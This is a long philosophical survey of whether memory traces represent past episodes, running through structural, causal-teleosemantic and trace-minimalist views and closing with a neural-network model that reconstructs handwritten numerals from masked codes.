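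Suppose Ann has three coins of different weights in her pocket, and Ben's smile had a beginning, a peak and an end. If we pair each coin with a stage at random and say that one stage "outranks" another when its coin is heavier, the coins share a structure with the smile. In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. Three things form nine such pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among the three stages, and one of them will match any relation we pick among the coins. Newman's argument shows that shared structure is easy to find, as Goodman's count of shared properties showed for likeness.

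The usual reply is to restrict which relations count. Shea requires that the relation among the vehicles make a difference to later processing or behaviour. The weights of Ann's coins make no difference to how she remembers Ben, so their correspondence with the smile does not count. Requiring the correspondence to help explain how the system succeeds at some task also restricts the relations among the things represented. "Earlier than" might help explain how Ann can describe the smile in the right order, but "outranks" explains nothing she does. Newman's theorem is still true, but no brain or machine relies on most of the relations it covers.

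Several philosophers contributed to this reply. Robert Cummins argued in the 1990s that maps are a good model for mental representation, and he distinguished what a representation's structure fits from its target, the thing someone applies it to. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, whom Lee and Calder quote, specified in 2004 that the relations among the vehicles must be *physical*. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that a structural correspondence can cause success, and Artiga draws on them and Shea for a test. If a system does better when the correspondence between the relations strengthens and worse when it weakens, that is evidence that the system uses the correspondence.

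The test can distinguish between two maps in the brain. One is in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. This layout is about as close to plain resemblance as anything in the brain. But cells that respond to neighbouring parts of the field tend to need strong connections with each other, and short connections save energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, Artiga argues, one could move some of the cells without changing their connections, and the animal would see as well as before. The layout would then correspond to the visual field without the brain using it as a map.

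The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains "place cells", each of which fires mainly when a rat is in a particular area. Neighbouring place cells are no more likely than others to stand for neighbouring places, so their layout does not resemble a map. But cells that stand for nearby places tend to activate one another, and before a rat runs along a path, the cells for places on that path can fire in the order in which the rat will reach those places. For his example, Shea supposes that rats choose a short route by choosing a short sequence of firing. If they do, weakening the match between activation and distance would make them take longer routes.

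Bees may provide a case that is closer to memory. Many animals that have found food near a landmark seem to store a snapshot of the view from there. Later they compare the snapshot with what they currently see, and move in whatever direction reduces the difference. The difference between the stored view and the present one corresponds to the distance between the food and the animal's current position, and the animal uses that correspondence to get back. Researchers still disagree about how bees calculate the difference, but on every model that Artiga discusses, a stored state helps guide the bee through a relation that mirrors a relation in the world, and the bee need not recognise the snapshot as a record. But the snapshot guides the bee to a place, and it would do so just as well if it were in no sense about the particular visit on which she took it.

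### Seven states and seven days

Even a correspondence that a system uses can leave open what the system's vehicles represent. Suppose a system has seven states, *s*₀ to *s*₆, arranged in a ring, and is sensitive to which states are neighbours. The days of the week also form a ring, since Monday follows Sunday. Let *R* be "is next to" for the states and *S* be "comes just before or just after" for the days. Researchers have found similar circles of weekdays in language models.

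There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the seven days to the seven states. Only a few preserve the relation of being neighbours. The state *s*₀ can stand for any of the seven days. Its neighbour *s*₁ must then stand for the day after or the day before, and once that is settled, so is everything else. With the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the successful assignments are

*f*(*s*ᵢ) = *k* + *i* (mod 7) and *f*(*s*ᵢ) = *k* − *i* (mod 7), for *k* = 0, 1, …, 6,

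where "mod 7" means that counting starts again at 0 after 6. That makes seven rotations in each of two directions, or 14 assignments. Every state stands for Monday in exactly two of them.

Structure therefore excludes 5,026 of the 5,040 possible assignments, but it does not settle which state is Monday. If the system always steps around the ring in one direction to get from a day to the next, seven assignments remain. If something outside the ring also ties one state to Monday, only one remains. Tying two states to their days would be enough even without a direction.

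A defender of structure might fairly say that the ring is unusually symmetrical. Suppose the system is also sensitive to a relation that holds only between two neighbouring states and mirrors the fact that Saturday and Sunday are both days off. Then only two of the 14 assignments remain: the right one, and one that exchanges Saturday with Sunday, Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Thursday. Adding a direction leaves only the right one. Most road maps are irregular enough to fit their region in only one way.

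But irregularity does not determine which region or which week the structure represents. The ring with two days off fits every ordinary week equally well, and it would also fit the week of a nurse who has Tuesdays and Wednesdays off. Without the days off, it would fit the seven notes of a major scale, which repeat at the octave. Ben's similar smiles on Monday and Tuesday present the same problem. The critics were right that something other than structure has to determine what the structure maps onto.

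Error also requires an anchor. Suppose damage to the system swaps the states for Tuesday and Wednesday in the ring. If a state stands for whichever day makes the whole ring fit best, the ring still fits perfectly, and the two states have exchanged contents. The new order is a mistake only if something else has already made one state stand for Tuesday and the other for Wednesday. Bea's mistake about the boat depends on an anchor in the same way.

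Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and later remembers a green car as blue. Someone she trusts tells her that it was green, and after a while she remembers it as green. Her memory now matches the crash better, but the improvement came from what she was told rather than what she saw. If matching the crash were all that made a memory a memory of it, the correction would have made hers a better example. For Martin and Deutscher, it now has a weaker claim to count as remembering, at least as regards the colour.

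A causal link is the obvious way to fix which episode a trace represents, and Martin and Deutscher's theory already includes one. The painter's picture is of the farm he saw, not of an identical farm in the next county, because only the farm he saw helped to produce the picture. Langland-Hassan points out that this works only if a single event produced the trace. If two visits to similar farms had shaped the same trace, its role in producing the picture would not determine which visit the painter was remembering.

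### Are structural representations more than detectors?

Defenders of structural representation usually want it both to fix what a state is about and to distinguish real representations from detectors, which are states that a particular kind of stimulus triggers and that have a particular effect. A thermostat's metal strip is a detector, and many philosophers are reluctant to say that it represents anything. William Ramsey, for example, requires a representation to do a recognisably representational job, and he thinks that inner maps and models do one but mere detectors don't. Artiga uses "structuralism" for the view that structural representations are both different from detectors and clear cases of representation *because* they exploit a structural correspondence.

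Some critics reply that detectors exploit structure too. Crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times as fast when it is "on" as when it is "off". The relation between its two states then corresponds to a relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise, and the cricket escapes from bats because the states match those conditions. On a loose definition, that makes the cell a structural representation. Artiga answers that the cricket uses each state but not the relation between them. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times as fast when "on" as when "off", and the cell still came on at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often.

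He then considers ways to tighten the definition. Each row of the table adds one requirement to those in the rows above it.

| What the definition requires | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The correspondence helps explain how the system uses its individual states | A cricket's on–off cell for ultrasound |
| The system also uses relations among the states | A bee's learned link between yellow flowers and nectar |
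| Some component responds to those relations | Cells that fire in step when two features belong to one object |
| The system performs several kinds of calculation on the states | An animal's stored snapshot of the view near food |
| The states work without current input from what they represent | A rat's place cells when it plans a route |

The bee's learned link is a problem for structuralists because it is so simple. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. When the paint disappears, these bees do worse than bees that learned about yellow from a field of sunflowers. The second group benefits because its link between yellow and nectar corresponds to a stable connection in the world. This use of relations passes the test, but the mechanism may be only two connected detectors.

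The conditions added in the later rows exclude such cases, but Artiga has two objections to relying on them. First, he suspects that these conditions, more than shared structure, are what make a state seem like a representation. Place cells look like a clear case of representation because a rat can use them to plan a route it is not currently running, and this would be impressive whatever the role of structure. Second, the conditions do not naturally belong together. For instance, a body clock can keep time for days without daylight, so a simple detector can also work without current input. A definition that requires all the features may therefore pick out a mixed collection rather than a scientific kind.

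These are good objections to structuralism, but they are weaker against the idea that structure contributes to what a trace is about. Artiga grants that structural correspondences help to explain success, and he leaves theories of content aside. His first objection also gives defenders of traces some encouragement, because every episodic memory is about something that is no longer there. If use in the absence of the thing represented makes a state a clear case of representation, Ann's trace has a good claim to be one when she recalls the smile at home.

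Lee and Calder are more optimistic about structural representation in general. They list four conditions: a structural correspondence, a role in guiding action, usability when the thing represented is absent, and the system's ability to detect errors. They treat these as sufficient for representation but not necessary, so a trace that failed one of them might still represent in some other way. Episodic traces have the most trouble meeting the last condition. A rat with a faulty map runs into a wall and can update the map, but Ann cannot go back to last Tuesday to check her memory. She can only compare it with what remains, such as a photograph or what Ben tells her.

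Lee and Calder divide the objections to structural representation into five types and argue that all of them can be answered. Three are conceptual. Some critics think it makes no sense for a neural state or an electrical circuit to represent anything, while others doubt that the four conditions give a state the function of a representation, or that they give it content. The other two are empirical, and concern whether the best theories in cognitive science need such states and how to interpret those theories. The weekday ring raises a doubt about content. A discovery about the brain could remove the 14-fold ambiguity only if it concerned something besides the ring's structure.

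It is also unclear where structural representation ends. In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), Shea reserves the term for cases in which a relation among vehicles itself represents a relation, as closely spaced contour lines on a map represent a steep slope. He denies that sentences work like this, because joining "Ben" to "smiled" puts almost no limits on what one can say, whereas the spacing of contour lines cannot also represent the colour of the land. Heemskerk and Piccinini disagree in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*. They argue that the relation between "that orange" and "is round" can mirror the relation between the orange and its roundness, and that maps and sentences differ only in how tightly they constrain what can be combined. If they are right, even Ann's diary entry "Ben smiled at the station" has a structural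 correspondence with what happened. The structural view would then cover nearly every complex representation and explain less about what is special to maps, grooves or traces.

Several philosophers, including Paul Churchland, have argued that the states inside trained neural networks mirror the structure of what the networks deal with. Artiga replies that this does not yet show that a network uses the mirrored relations. Applying his test would mean weakening the correspondence between the relations while keeping each state matched to its own object, then checking whether the network performs worse.

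## The view that causes and functions fix what a trace is about

Something outside the ring of weekdays had to tie one of its states to Monday. Many philosophers think causation can do this, and that a state with the right causal connections can represent something it does not resemble at all. A tree stump with twelve rings, for example, records twelve years of growth. The number of rings also matches the age of every other twelve-year-old tree, but the stump records this tree's life only because those years produced the rings. A car's low-fuel light doesn't even match what it represents in number, and comes on when the tank is nearly empty.

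Words also don't resemble what they stand for, but they got their meanings from people who could already think, so explaining thought in terms of words would be circular. Tree rings, by contrast, represented a tree's age before anyone counted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers since Dennis Stampe's 1977 work have tried to use this simple kind of representation to explain how thoughts, which can be false, represent things.

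### Information and the disjunction problem

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave the causal idea an exact form. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

Pr(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while Pr(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. If you know that your opponent's knight can only be on one of two squares, the news that it isn't on the first carries the information that it is on the second. A simple device knows nothing, so *k* drops out. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given that reading, the tank is certain to contain some. This certainty depends on background conditions that Dretske holds fixed, such as an unbroken spring.

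Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought that Dretske was mistaken to require a probability of 1. Dretske's best reason for requiring it is that a lower threshold would let information be lost through repeated copying. Suppose 0.9 were enough. If a photocopy made some feature of the original 0.91 probable, and a copy of that photocopy made the same feature of the photocopy 0.91 probable, then the second copy alone might make the feature of the original only 0.83 probable. The information about the original would be lost even though each copy met the threshold. This matters for memory because a trace comes at the end of a chain.

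Under this strict definition, information is always true. If the needle of a fuel gauge sticks at half full and the tank runs dry, the needle carries no information about the petrol, rather than false information. But Bea's memory of the boat is partly wrong, so representing something cannot just be carrying information about it.

Dretske has an example about twins that makes the difficulty clearer. You cannot know that Jimmy is home by seeing him come through the door if it might have been his twin, Johnny. Suppose that a state *r* arises in a neighbour's brain whenever she sees either twin come in, and that nine times out of ten it is Jimmy. Then

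Pr(Jimmy | *r*) = 0.9 and Pr(Jimmy or Johnny | *r*) = 1.

*r* carries only the information that one of the twins has come in. If that is what *r* represents, the neighbour is right every time, whereas we want to say that *r* represents Jimmy and that she is wrong one time in ten. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory counts every mistake as a correct representation of "this or that", in this case "Jimmy or Johnny". Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would not help, since "Jimmy or Johnny" is always at least as probable as "Jimmy".

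### Functions and learning

The stuck gauge carries no information about the petrol, but its function is still to show how much there is. If a state represents what it has the function of indicating, it can represent something falsely by performing that function badly.

Gauges get their functions from designers, but biologists also attribute functions to organs that nobody designed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of this approach usually hold that an organ's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured organs of that type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals to survive. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Theories that explain content in terms of such functions are called teleosemantic. Most also allow for other kinds of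 selection, such as learning, and training might give functions to the states of an artificial network.

In Dretske's original theory, a state gets its content during a learning period in which only the right things trigger it. If anything else triggers it later, the state is in error. Suppose the neighbour learned to recognise Jimmy while Johnny was abroad. When Johnny comes back and triggers the same state, she misrepresents him as Jimmy.

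Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from later use, and that the wrong thing would often have triggered the state during training if it had been there. We could then equally say that the neighbour learned to recognise Jimmy-or-Johnny. A teacher's intention that she should learn about Jimmy would settle the matter, but only by explaining the content of one mind by the content of another. A better answer is that functions depend on what actually happened, and Johnny played no part in her learning. But Jimmy's appearance did play a part, so the state could still represent either Jimmy or anyone who looks like him.

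Dretske later proposed that learning recruits a state to control some movement *because* of what the state indicates. If indicating requires a probability of 1, the state must never misfire while the animal is learning, which is a demanding condition for any animal to meet. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

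### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories that do not need perfect reliability. Philosophers often compare them by asking about a frog that catches a fly:

1. A fly passes in front of the frog.
2. Light from the fly makes a small, dark, moving image on the frog's retina.
3. A certain state arises in the frog's visual system.
4. The state sets off the tongue, and the frog swallows the fly.
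5. The fly nourishes the frog, which helps it to survive and breed.

Does the state in step 3 represent flies or small, dark, moving things? Fodor argued that if the two always went together where frogs evolved, natural selection could not favour detecting one over detecting the other. The usual reply is that selection can favour one of two things that go together if only that one helped, as it favoured the heart's pumping over its thumping. But here both helped, because the frog got its food by responding to small, dark, moving things.

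Millikan looks at the consumer of the state, which in the frog is the system that catches prey. She asks what had to be true of the world when using the state helped such systems survive. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state represents frog food. *Teleosemantics* applies her approach to vervet monkeys, which run into trees on hearing one alarm call, look up on hearing another and look down on hearing a third. These responses are useful against leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls represent those predators.

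Snapping also helped frogs only where there was oxygen and gravity. Millikan excludes these conditions because they do not vary with the frog's state. Others are harder for her to exclude. A meal did not help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a hungry crow was nearby, so her critics say that the state would have to represent something like uninfected food with no crow nearby.

Neander looks at the system that produces the state. That system can only have the function of responding to things it can respond to, and a frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients. On her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving. If a frog snaps at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it, Millikan counts this as a misrepresentation and Neander does not. Her view still allows for error, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is not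 small or dark enough.

Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state that red things cause. The kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of predators, because that is what made it useful, while on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski thinks that a kimu would happily walk into a crowd of predators to reach a red flag. This is easier to explain if the state represents red, though Millikan accepts that her theory makes it represent the absence of predators.

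Fodor's own theory does not rely on functions. He proposed that a state represents dogs rather than foxes if foxes trigger it only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering the state, foxes would stop too, but foxes could stop while dogs continued. He called this asymmetric dependence. The theory fails for the twins, because neither could stop triggering the neighbour's state without the other stopping too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade.

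According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has convincingly solved the problem of the frog's rival contents. Millikan and Neander disagree about whether the frog represents the thing in front of it as food or as something small and dark, but they can agree about *which* thing it represents. The problem therefore matters less than it might for memory traces, because the harder question about episodic memory has been which episode a trace concerns.

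### Two dinners

Suppose Ann had dinner with Ben on Monday and again on Tuesday. They sat at the same table, ate the same food and had the same conversation, and nobody could have told the two evenings apart. After dinner on Tuesday, Ann took a drug like Mary's, which stopped that evening from leaving a trace. A week later she recalls a dinner with Ben.

She is remembering Monday's dinner. As with Ben's two smiles, neither resemblance nor structural correspondence determines which evening the trace is about. But Monday's dinner produced the trace, and Tuesday's had nothing to do with it. That is a fact even though nobody could discover it by examining the trace alone, just as nobody could learn from Jimmy's face that he was not Johnny.

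Ann can also get Monday's dinner wrong, as Bea did with the boat. If Ben wore a red scarf on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, and Ann now recalls a blue one, she is remembering Monday inaccurately, even though her memory fits Tuesday better.

Functions alone could not settle which dinner Ann remembers. Natural selection cannot have favoured traces of this particular dinner, because nobody had one before Ann. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for David Papineau's theory of desire, with the example of the first person ever to want to wear carrots for horns and dance around a magnolia tree. For memory, a natural solution is to assign the function to Ann's memory system rather than to any single trace. If the system's function is to let her later thoughts and actions depend on whichever episode formed a trace, then the trace's causal history can settle which episode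 it is about.

This solution is harder to apply if both dinners altered the same connections in Ann's brain. Robins argues that when traces are distributed patterns of this kind, nobody can follow the causal history of an individual memory through them. She concludes that the causal theory cannot be right if all traces are like that. A defender might answer that each dinner could still make its own difference to what Ann recalls, even if no part of her brain stored that dinner alone. But if the two dinners contributed in exactly the same way, causal history would give no reason to choose between them, and perhaps Ann would remember only what dinners with Ben are like.

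### Which link in the chain?

Ann's trace had other causes besides Monday's dinner. Light from Ben's face made a pattern on her retinas, which set off signals in her brain. Why is the trace about the dinner and not the pattern?

Probabilities do not provide a good answer. Let *X* be the dinner, *C* the retinal pattern and *B* the brain state. If the dinner affects the brain state only by way of the retinal pattern, then

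Pr(*B* | *X*) = Pr(*B* | *C*) Pr(*C* | *X*) + Pr(*B* | not-*C*) Pr(not-*C* | *X*).

This is a weighted average of Pr(*B* | *C*) and the smaller number Pr(*B* | not-*C*), so it cannot exceed Pr(*B* | *C*). A theory on which a state represents whatever makes it most probable will therefore never imply that the state represents the dinner rather than the retinal pattern. A theory on which a state represents whatever is most probable *given* the state can imply that it represents the more distant cause, but this theory faces the disjunction problem, because "*X* or *Y*" is at least as probable as *X*. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine eight theories that use only causes and probabilities, and 240 combinations of them, and prove that none can solve both problems. Their proof does not cover theories that also use functions.

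Dretske found the same problem in certain ocean bacteria that can live only without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down to oxygen-free sediment. Someone who holds a bar magnet near them can draw them up into water containing oxygen, which kills them. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake about oxygen, but if the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they indicated it correctly. Dretske suggested that an animal can represent the distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, since no fixed list of nearer causes would then be complete. Barry Loewer replied that the list is finite because learning stops at death.

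Neander's answer is better. A visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse. Natural selection favoured the response to light because it enabled the response to objects, so the state represents the object. Memory plausibly works in a similar way. Keeping the effects of a retinal pattern is useful to Ann mainly because it preserves something about the dinner, such as what Ben said or which dish made her ill. Her trace of the dinner is not a record of earlier causes such as the invitation, because it might have been just the same whether Ben or Ann had suggested going out.

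### Relearning from a friend

A causal chain can also leave Ann's head and come back. Suppose she tells her sister about Monday's dinner, then forgets it completely, and her sister later describes it to her. Ann has relearned what happened but does not remember it, like Oscar, who heard about his own accident from Bert.

This is a problem for any theory on which every causal chain from an episode produces a memory of it, but less of a problem for the claim that causes fix which episode a state is about. What Ann has learned from her sister is still about Monday's dinner, because the story started there. Robins distinguishes having content from being a memory trace, and causal history can give a state its content without making it a trace.

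Michaelian and Robins explain that Martin and Deutscher's theory allows a lot of prompting. Ann's sister might mention every detail of the evening, and Ann might still be remembering it. On this theory, she remembers the dinner only if a state she acquired from it is active in producing her present thought. As with the journals in the attic, the difference depends on when and how she acquired the state behind that thought, so the causal theory needs traces with distinct histories.

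### Causing and being about

A critic can accept all these facts about causes and still deny that they make a trace about anything. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm argued that aboutness cannot be a physical relation, because a physical relation requires both of the things it relates to exist. The sun can shine only on a garden that exists, but a child can love Santa even though he does not exist. The problem arises even for memory, which is normally of events that happened, because people also seem to remember dinners that never took place, and those dinners cannot have caused anything.

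Defenders of functional theories can reply that being about something differs from being caused by it. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating something that is not there. Causes matter because they are part of the history that gives the state its function. Defenders can give the same reply to Tallis's complaint that causation runs the wrong way for aboutness. For the dinner that never happened, they can add that Ann combines representations of Ben, restaurants and food, each with its own history. But philosophers do not agree on how simple representations combine into complex ones, so this part of the reply is incomplete.

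Having a function may also not be enough for having content. On Shea's 2018 theory, correlations become content when a system exploits them to produce an outcome persistently and in spite of obstacles. A rat, for instance, can reach food by a short route or by a detour around a barrier. Tracing each cause inside the rat does not explain why these different movements end at the same place. We can explain this by treating some of the rat's neural states as representing locations. A thermostat, by contrast, stops working when a part breaks, so saying that it represents the temperature does not help explain what it does.

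Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, criticises Shea from an externalist position. She accepts that people use representations but objects to positing *internal* ones. She agrees that describing neural states as representations can be useful, but denies that this shows they really have content. Shea compares such descriptions only with step-by-step causal ones, and she thinks he should also have considered theories that explain flexible behaviour by the changing interactions of body, brain and surroundings. She adds that neurons could lose their supposed content and still play a role in the brain, whereas a thought that lost its content would no longer be a thought.

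Her last argument is weak, because the ink marks on a shopping list mean something now even though they could lose that meaning and stay on the paper. Her doubt about whether content has any effect is more serious, and the example of the two dinners strengthens it. If Tuesday's dinner, rather than Monday's, had produced Ann's trace, her neurons could have been in exactly the same state, and she would have said the same things. So the trace's origin, which makes it about Monday, makes no difference to what the trace does now.

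It does make a difference to explanations of the kind De Brigard defends, which say what would have happened if things had been different. If Ben had ordered fish on Monday, Ann would now recall him eating fish. If he had ordered fish on Tuesday, her recollection would be the same. Defenders of traces can say that this is what it takes for her trace to be about Monday. But someone who rejects content could accept both claims and say that they are only about what caused her recollection.

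## The view that traces guide remembering without having content

Monday's dinner could have caused Ann's recollection even if nothing in her brain was about the dinner in the meantime. Several philosophers now think memory works roughly this way. Unlike Malcolm, they use traces to explain remembering, but they deny that a trace stores a picture or description of an episode. On most of their views, Ann's brain puts the scene together when she remembers it, and she is not in a state that is about the dinner until then.

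One reason for thinking this is that people's mistakes reflect their general knowledge. De Brigard's *Simulationism and Memory Traces* describes a 1981 experiment in which Brewer and Treyens asked people to wait in an office that the researchers had secretly stocked with ordinary and unexpected objects. The participants were then taken to another room and asked which objects on a list had been in the office. They were more likely to "remember" an absent object if it was the kind of thing offices usually contain, so their knowledge of offices had evidently contributed to their memories. But people would make the same mistakes if they kept a partial record of the room and guessed the rest, so the experiment doesn't show that they had no record.

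### Trace minimalism

The philosopher Markus Werning proposed trace minimalism in 2020. On this theory, a trace is a causal link to one past experience and has no content of its own. Werning and Liefke, in *Remembering Dreams*, illustrate it with the sight of a cat chasing a bird, which produces a pattern of activity across the cortex. They suppose that the brain has a pattern for each category and each role, and that it binds them together and adds up the results:

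cat ⊗ agent + chase ⊗ event + bird ⊗ patient.

The symbol ⊗ stands for an operation that combines two patterns into a new one. If "cat" and "bird" swapped roles, the total would represent a bird chasing a cat.

The trace preserves only a sparse fragment of this total, through connections between the hippocampus and the cortex. No part of the fragment stands for a cat or for chasing. To remember, the brain completes the fragment using regularities it has learned over a lifetime, such as what cats usually do. A different scene may fit the same fragment, and if the brain arrives at that one, the memory is false. Werning compares this with theories of perception in which the brain predicts what is in front of it and sparse signals from the senses correct the prediction.

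The theory denies that memory traces are representational. Werning and Liefke use that word for states that sort things into categories and whose complex contents depend on the contents and arrangement of their parts. They chose this meaning because they think Martin and Deutscher's "structural analogue" amounts to the same thing. They accept that a trace has a cause, belongs to one experience, and carries some information about the brain state it came from. Their definition is narrow. A bee's snapshot of the view near food may not sort anything into categories, but it guides the bee by a structural correspondence. Someone who thinks this is enough for representation could accept Werning's mechanism and still say that the trace has content.

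Werning and Liefke also argue from efficiency. People already know what dinners are like, so storing the plates and chairs separately for every dinner would be wasteful. A memory system that preserved every detail might also make worse predictions, because it would fit the accidental details of past events too closely. These are good reasons for a trace to store little, but a trace that stores little can still have content, just as Ann's diary entry about Ben's smile has content despite being short.

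### What the neighbouring views deny

De Brigard thinks of a trace as a disposition, the tendency of a network spanning the cortex and hippocampus to return to the state it was in during an experience. When someone sees a boat capsize, the sight and sound activate different parts of the cortex, and cells in the hippocampus form an "index" that links them. A later question about boats reactivates part of the pattern, and the activity spreads to the index, which helps to reactivate the rest. De Brigard denies that anything in the network stores the content between the experience and the recall. The index holds something like instructions for reactivating the cortex, not a compressed copy of the event. A copy would need something to decompress it, and he doubts that the small hippocampus could hold all the detail that the cortex represents.

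He recalls memorising the chorus of a Beatles song before he knew any English. Years later he heard it again, sang along, and understood the words for the first time. The network had returned to something like its old state, but the content had changed because he had learned English in between. This shows that the trace did not contain the *meaning* of the words, but not that it lacked their sound, which he had retained all along.

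In *Engrams as Mental Files*, Andonovski objects that a bare disposition to recreate a state cannot explain why someone recreates it. This resembles Bernecker's point about the fragile glass. De Brigard can reply that strengthened connections give the disposition a physical basis. But then his opponents can ask whether this basis has content, and calling the trace a disposition does not answer that question.

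Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory instead denies that a memory must be caused by the experience of the remembered event. On this theory, Ann remembers an event if she now represents it and the representation was produced by a reliable system for constructing episodes, aimed at representing her personal past. Langland-Hassan reports that Michaelian at first struggled to separate remembering from relearning and now thinks they should not be distinguished. On that view, Ann could remember Monday's dinner even if everything she now knows about it came from her sister.

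De Brigard, who defended a version of the simulation theory in 2014, overstates when he says that it has no use for traces. Michaelian used traces in his 2016 book and has since argued that forgetting cannot be explained without them. His traces are "constructive", meaning that they supply material for building a scene rather than preserve one finished scene per episode. He denies only that remembering an episode always requires a contribution from a trace of that episode. De Brigard's own case for traces now includes a real counterpart of Mary's drug. Propranolol, given just after an animal's memory is reactivated, can weaken that memory and leave others intact.

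Daniel Hutto and Anco Peeters reject representation the most fully. As enactivists, they explain the mind through what living things do rather than through inner representations. Like Werning, they allow traces without content to connect an experience with later remembering. But Werning thinks the finished memory is a representation, while they think even remembering involves no representation. They therefore have to locate Bea's mistake about the boat somewhere other than in her memory, perhaps in what she says about it.

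### Borrowed reference

If Ann's trace has no content, something else has to make her memory a memory of Monday's dinner. Werning and Liefke propose that a memory inherits its reference from the original experience, which they call referential parasitism. Ann's experience on Monday was about Ben and the restaurant. The trace connects her recollection with that experience and no other, so her recollection is about the same things.

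They developed this idea to explain memories of dreams. Leyla dreams that she is ploughing a field of sunflowers, and later tells her therapist that the plants were roses. Her mistake makes sense only if she is remembering the plants *in the dream*, because no real field caused the dream and, as with Bea's boat, her memory cannot simply be about whatever fits it best.

Werning and Liefke put this more formally. Let ω(*e*) be the scene that an experience *e* presents, *w*₁ the scene that settles what a memory is about, and *w*₂ the scene as the memory presents it. Then:

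- in remembering, *w*₁ = ω(*e*) for some experience *e* that the person had, and *w*₂ = *w*₁;
- in misremembering, *w*₁ = ω(*e*) for some such experience, but *w*₂ ≠ *w*₁;
- in confabulation, the person had no experience *e* for which *w*₁ = ω(*e*).

For memories of real events, *w*₁ must also belong to the actual world. In the brain, the trace performs the function of ω by linking the memory to one particular experience, which can be a perception or a dream.

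This account neatly explains how a memory can be about the right event and still get it wrong. But it assumes that the original experience was about something, and Werning and Liefke leave open what made it so. In Robins's terms, they address what is special about memory and postpone the general question about content. Their account also requires each recollection to lead back to a single experience, which is hard to guarantee if two dinners altered the same connections.

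Their account also does not show that the trace itself refers to nothing. A cloakroom ticket leads to one coat without describing it. Some people would say the number on the ticket refers to the coat, and others would say it is only a means of getting the coat back.

### A network that remembers numerals

At the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues, including Werning, presented a neural network that works as trace minimalism describes (*From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past*). The network's "experiences" are images of two-digit numerals, made by joining handwritten digits. It was trained only on multiples of three, whose digits follow a simple rule: 0, 3, 6 and 9 go with one another, while 1, 4 and 7 go with 2, 5 and 8. Of the 34 such numerals from 00 to 99, the researchers kept 00, 36 and 72 out of the training set to test whether the network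 had learned the rule.

The network remembers a numeral in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a list of entries from a limited codebook. It belongs to a vector-quantised autoencoder, a network that learns to turn images into such lists and back again.
2. A random mask deletes a chosen percentage of the entries. The entries that survive are the trace.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, fills the gaps. It has learned which entries tend to occur together, both within a digit and across the two digits.
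4. A decoder turns the completed list back into an image.

A separate classifier scores the result by trying to read the final image. The researchers call the memory of one digit reliable if the classifier is right at least 80% of the time, and they require 64% (0.8²) for both digits together. They also decode the trace without filling its gaps. They call a trace minimal at the masking level where the completed version only just reaches the threshold and the uncompleted version does not.

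| What the classifier reads | Highest reliable masking level |
|---|---|
| Second digit, gaps unfilled | 25% |
| Second digit, gaps filled, first digit wholly masked | 54% |
| Second digit, gaps filled, both digits masked equally (multiples of three) | 62% |
| Both digits, gaps filled (multiples of three) | 63% |

At 62% masking, filling the gaps changed the classifier's accuracy on the second digit by about 33%. At 63% masking, with the gaps unfilled, the classifier read both digits correctly only about 10% of the time. With the gaps filled, accuracy was about 19% lower for numerals that were not multiples of three. The network also did well on the three numerals it had never seen, so it had learned the rule and not just a list. The digits it remembered varied less than the originals, much as people's memories drift towards what is typical.

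Righetti and colleagues estimate that the minimal trace holds 3.16% as much information as the original image. They compared the sizes of compressed files and assumed that a trace with 63% of its entries deleted holds 37% as much as the full list. This implies that the full list holds about 8.5% as much as the image. So most of the reduction happened between the image and the full list, which the researchers still count as representational.

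The researchers present the model as a proof of principle and do not claim that it reproduces patterns of brain activity. It shows that a system can rebuild a numeral from a fragment and general knowledge, but not that brains do this, because the researchers chose to make the trace a random part of the code. We also cannot learn from the mask how traces in a brain change over days while new experiences alter the same connections. Finally, rebuilding a numeral differs from remembering an episode. If the network saw the same image on Monday and on Tuesday, a perfect reconstruction would not reveal which occasion it came from.

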